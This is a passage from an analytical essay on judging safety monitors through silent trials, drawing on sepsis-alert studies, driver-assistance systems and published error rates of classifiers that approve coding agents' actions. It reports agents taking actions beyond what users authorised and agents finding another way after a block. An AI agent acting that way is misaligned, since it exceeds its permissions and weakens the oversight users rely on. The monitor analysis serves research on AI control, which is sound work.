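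Silent operation also allows hospitals to estimate how many warnings staff would receive, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out, but the results depend on how they count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 31,951 hospital stays to evaluate a model that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When each patient was counted once, using the highest score, 14.5% of the warnings were right, compared with only 4% when every prediction was counted. The same problem arises when a warehouse monitor flags ten consecutive steps of one turn, so its designer should decide before the trial whether this is one false alarm or ten.

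*Transforming sepsis management* notes that even silent deployment raises ethical problems, because it complicates informed consent and equipoise, the principle that a trial is fair only while doctors are unsure which option is better. If a model already seems to detect sepsis earlier than staff do, hiding its warnings may deprive patients of treatment. This objection is weak for a first trial of an untested model, such as the kidney model, but grows stronger the longer a successful trial continues.

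### Classifiers that approve an agent's actions

Two AI developers have published error rates for classifiers that decide whether a coding agent may carry out an action. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a language model in place of the user's approval. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent Codex, Auto-review, reviews actions that would leave the agent's sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on requests that users had approved and on synthetic dangerous cases.

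| Test | Error | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 10,000 real actions | 0.4% blocked needlessly | Not explained |
| Anthropic, 52 real dangerous actions | 17% missed | An employee refused the action, or someone flagged it later |
| OpenAI, real requests | 0.9% not approved | The user had approved the request |
| OpenAI, synthetic cases of agents overstepping instructions | 9.7% missed | The design of the test |

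Most of the real actions in the first and third rows had presumably run, so these tests resemble an observe-only phase. But neither company reports checking what happened afterwards. OpenAI's figure measures disagreement with users, and Anthropic does not explain how it established that its 10,000 actions were harmless.

The 0.4% rate corresponds to about 40 false alarms, so chance alone gives it a typical relative error of about 16%. The miss rate is much less certain because it is based on only 52 cases, which give a 95% range of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the sample is small because it had to capture agents attempting something dangerous in real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because ordinary traffic contained too few dangerous ones. In their illustration of typical use, Auto-review rejects 7 of every 10,000 actions, so collecting even 100 rejections would take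 more than 140,000 actions.

A user's approval is also a weak label. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, and at one point a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The command never ran, whatever the tester decided. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have had little reason to be careful, and Anthropic used the result to justify making auto mode the default. Still, if real users approve dangerous commands even a fraction as often, some of the disagreements counted as false alarms in OpenAI's test may have been correct refusals.

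Planted commands test for misses without causing harm, but they don't measure false alarms. This may be acceptable for coding agents. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds another way after a block, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry, while a missed leak can be permanent. Tesla had more reason to start with an observe-only phase, because its false alarms could injure people and a driver was there to handle real obstacles.

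### What the driver and the clinician hide

Silent phases in cars and hospitals were acceptable because someone else was still preventing harm. But this also left the designer with fewer harmful outcomes to count. Suppose 100 of a million approaches to an obstacle would end in a collision if nobody braked, and drivers prevent 95 of them. Only 5 collisions happen, and an estimate based on them has a typical error of about 45%. Seeing 100 collisions would take 20 million approaches. Even then, the designer would be measuring the risk of the car with its driver, which is a twentieth of the risk if nobody braked.

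Counting the driver's interventions instead would overstate the danger, since people also brake when they don't need to. Cases where the person did nothing can't simply stand in for cases where they intervened, either. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* discusses a study of sepsis alerts in which mortality was 18.7% lower among patients whose care teams confirmed the alert within three hours. According to the review, teams may respond faster when patients are more obviously ill or more staff are on shift, and both the severity of illness and staffing affect survival regardless of the alert.

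The table shows what a designer can learn from each combination of verdict and response.

| Silent verdict | The person does nothing | The person steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A safe outcome reveals a false alarm; harm confirms the warning | Nobody knows whether the warning was right |
| Allow | Harm reveals a miss | The monitor may have missed a danger, or the person may have been too cautious |

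A silent trial can therefore still find many false alarms, as well as cases that both the monitor and the person missed. It can also reveal faults that don't depend on the hidden outcome, such as images in the wrong format or too many warnings to handle.

Late warnings are another such fault, because the log records when the person responded. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* checked whether a model could identify patients before clinicians acted. The model's ranking score changed little or not at all when limited to predictions made before clinicians ordered blood cultures and antibiotics. Under one definition of sepsis, the score fell to 0.75 when limited to predictions made before the first lactic acid test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. A driving monitor that would brake only after the driver has braked could look accurate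 in a silent trial even though it would not prevent any crashes.

The protection also depends on the person staying alert. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If warehouse supervisors tire in the same way, more flagged turns will go ahead late in a shift, and the log will contain more real outcomes, including injuries.

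An agent that works without supervision has no person to stop its harmful actions, so the full harm rate applies from the first action. With a supervisor, the designer learns least about the actions that both the person and the monitor would stop, which are probably the most dangerous ones. The designer can estimate what would have happened without the intervention, as Waymo did by simulating its test drivers' takeovers, or allow a few of these actions at random if the possible harm is minor. Otherwise, the monitor has to start blocking them before anyone knows how often it is right.
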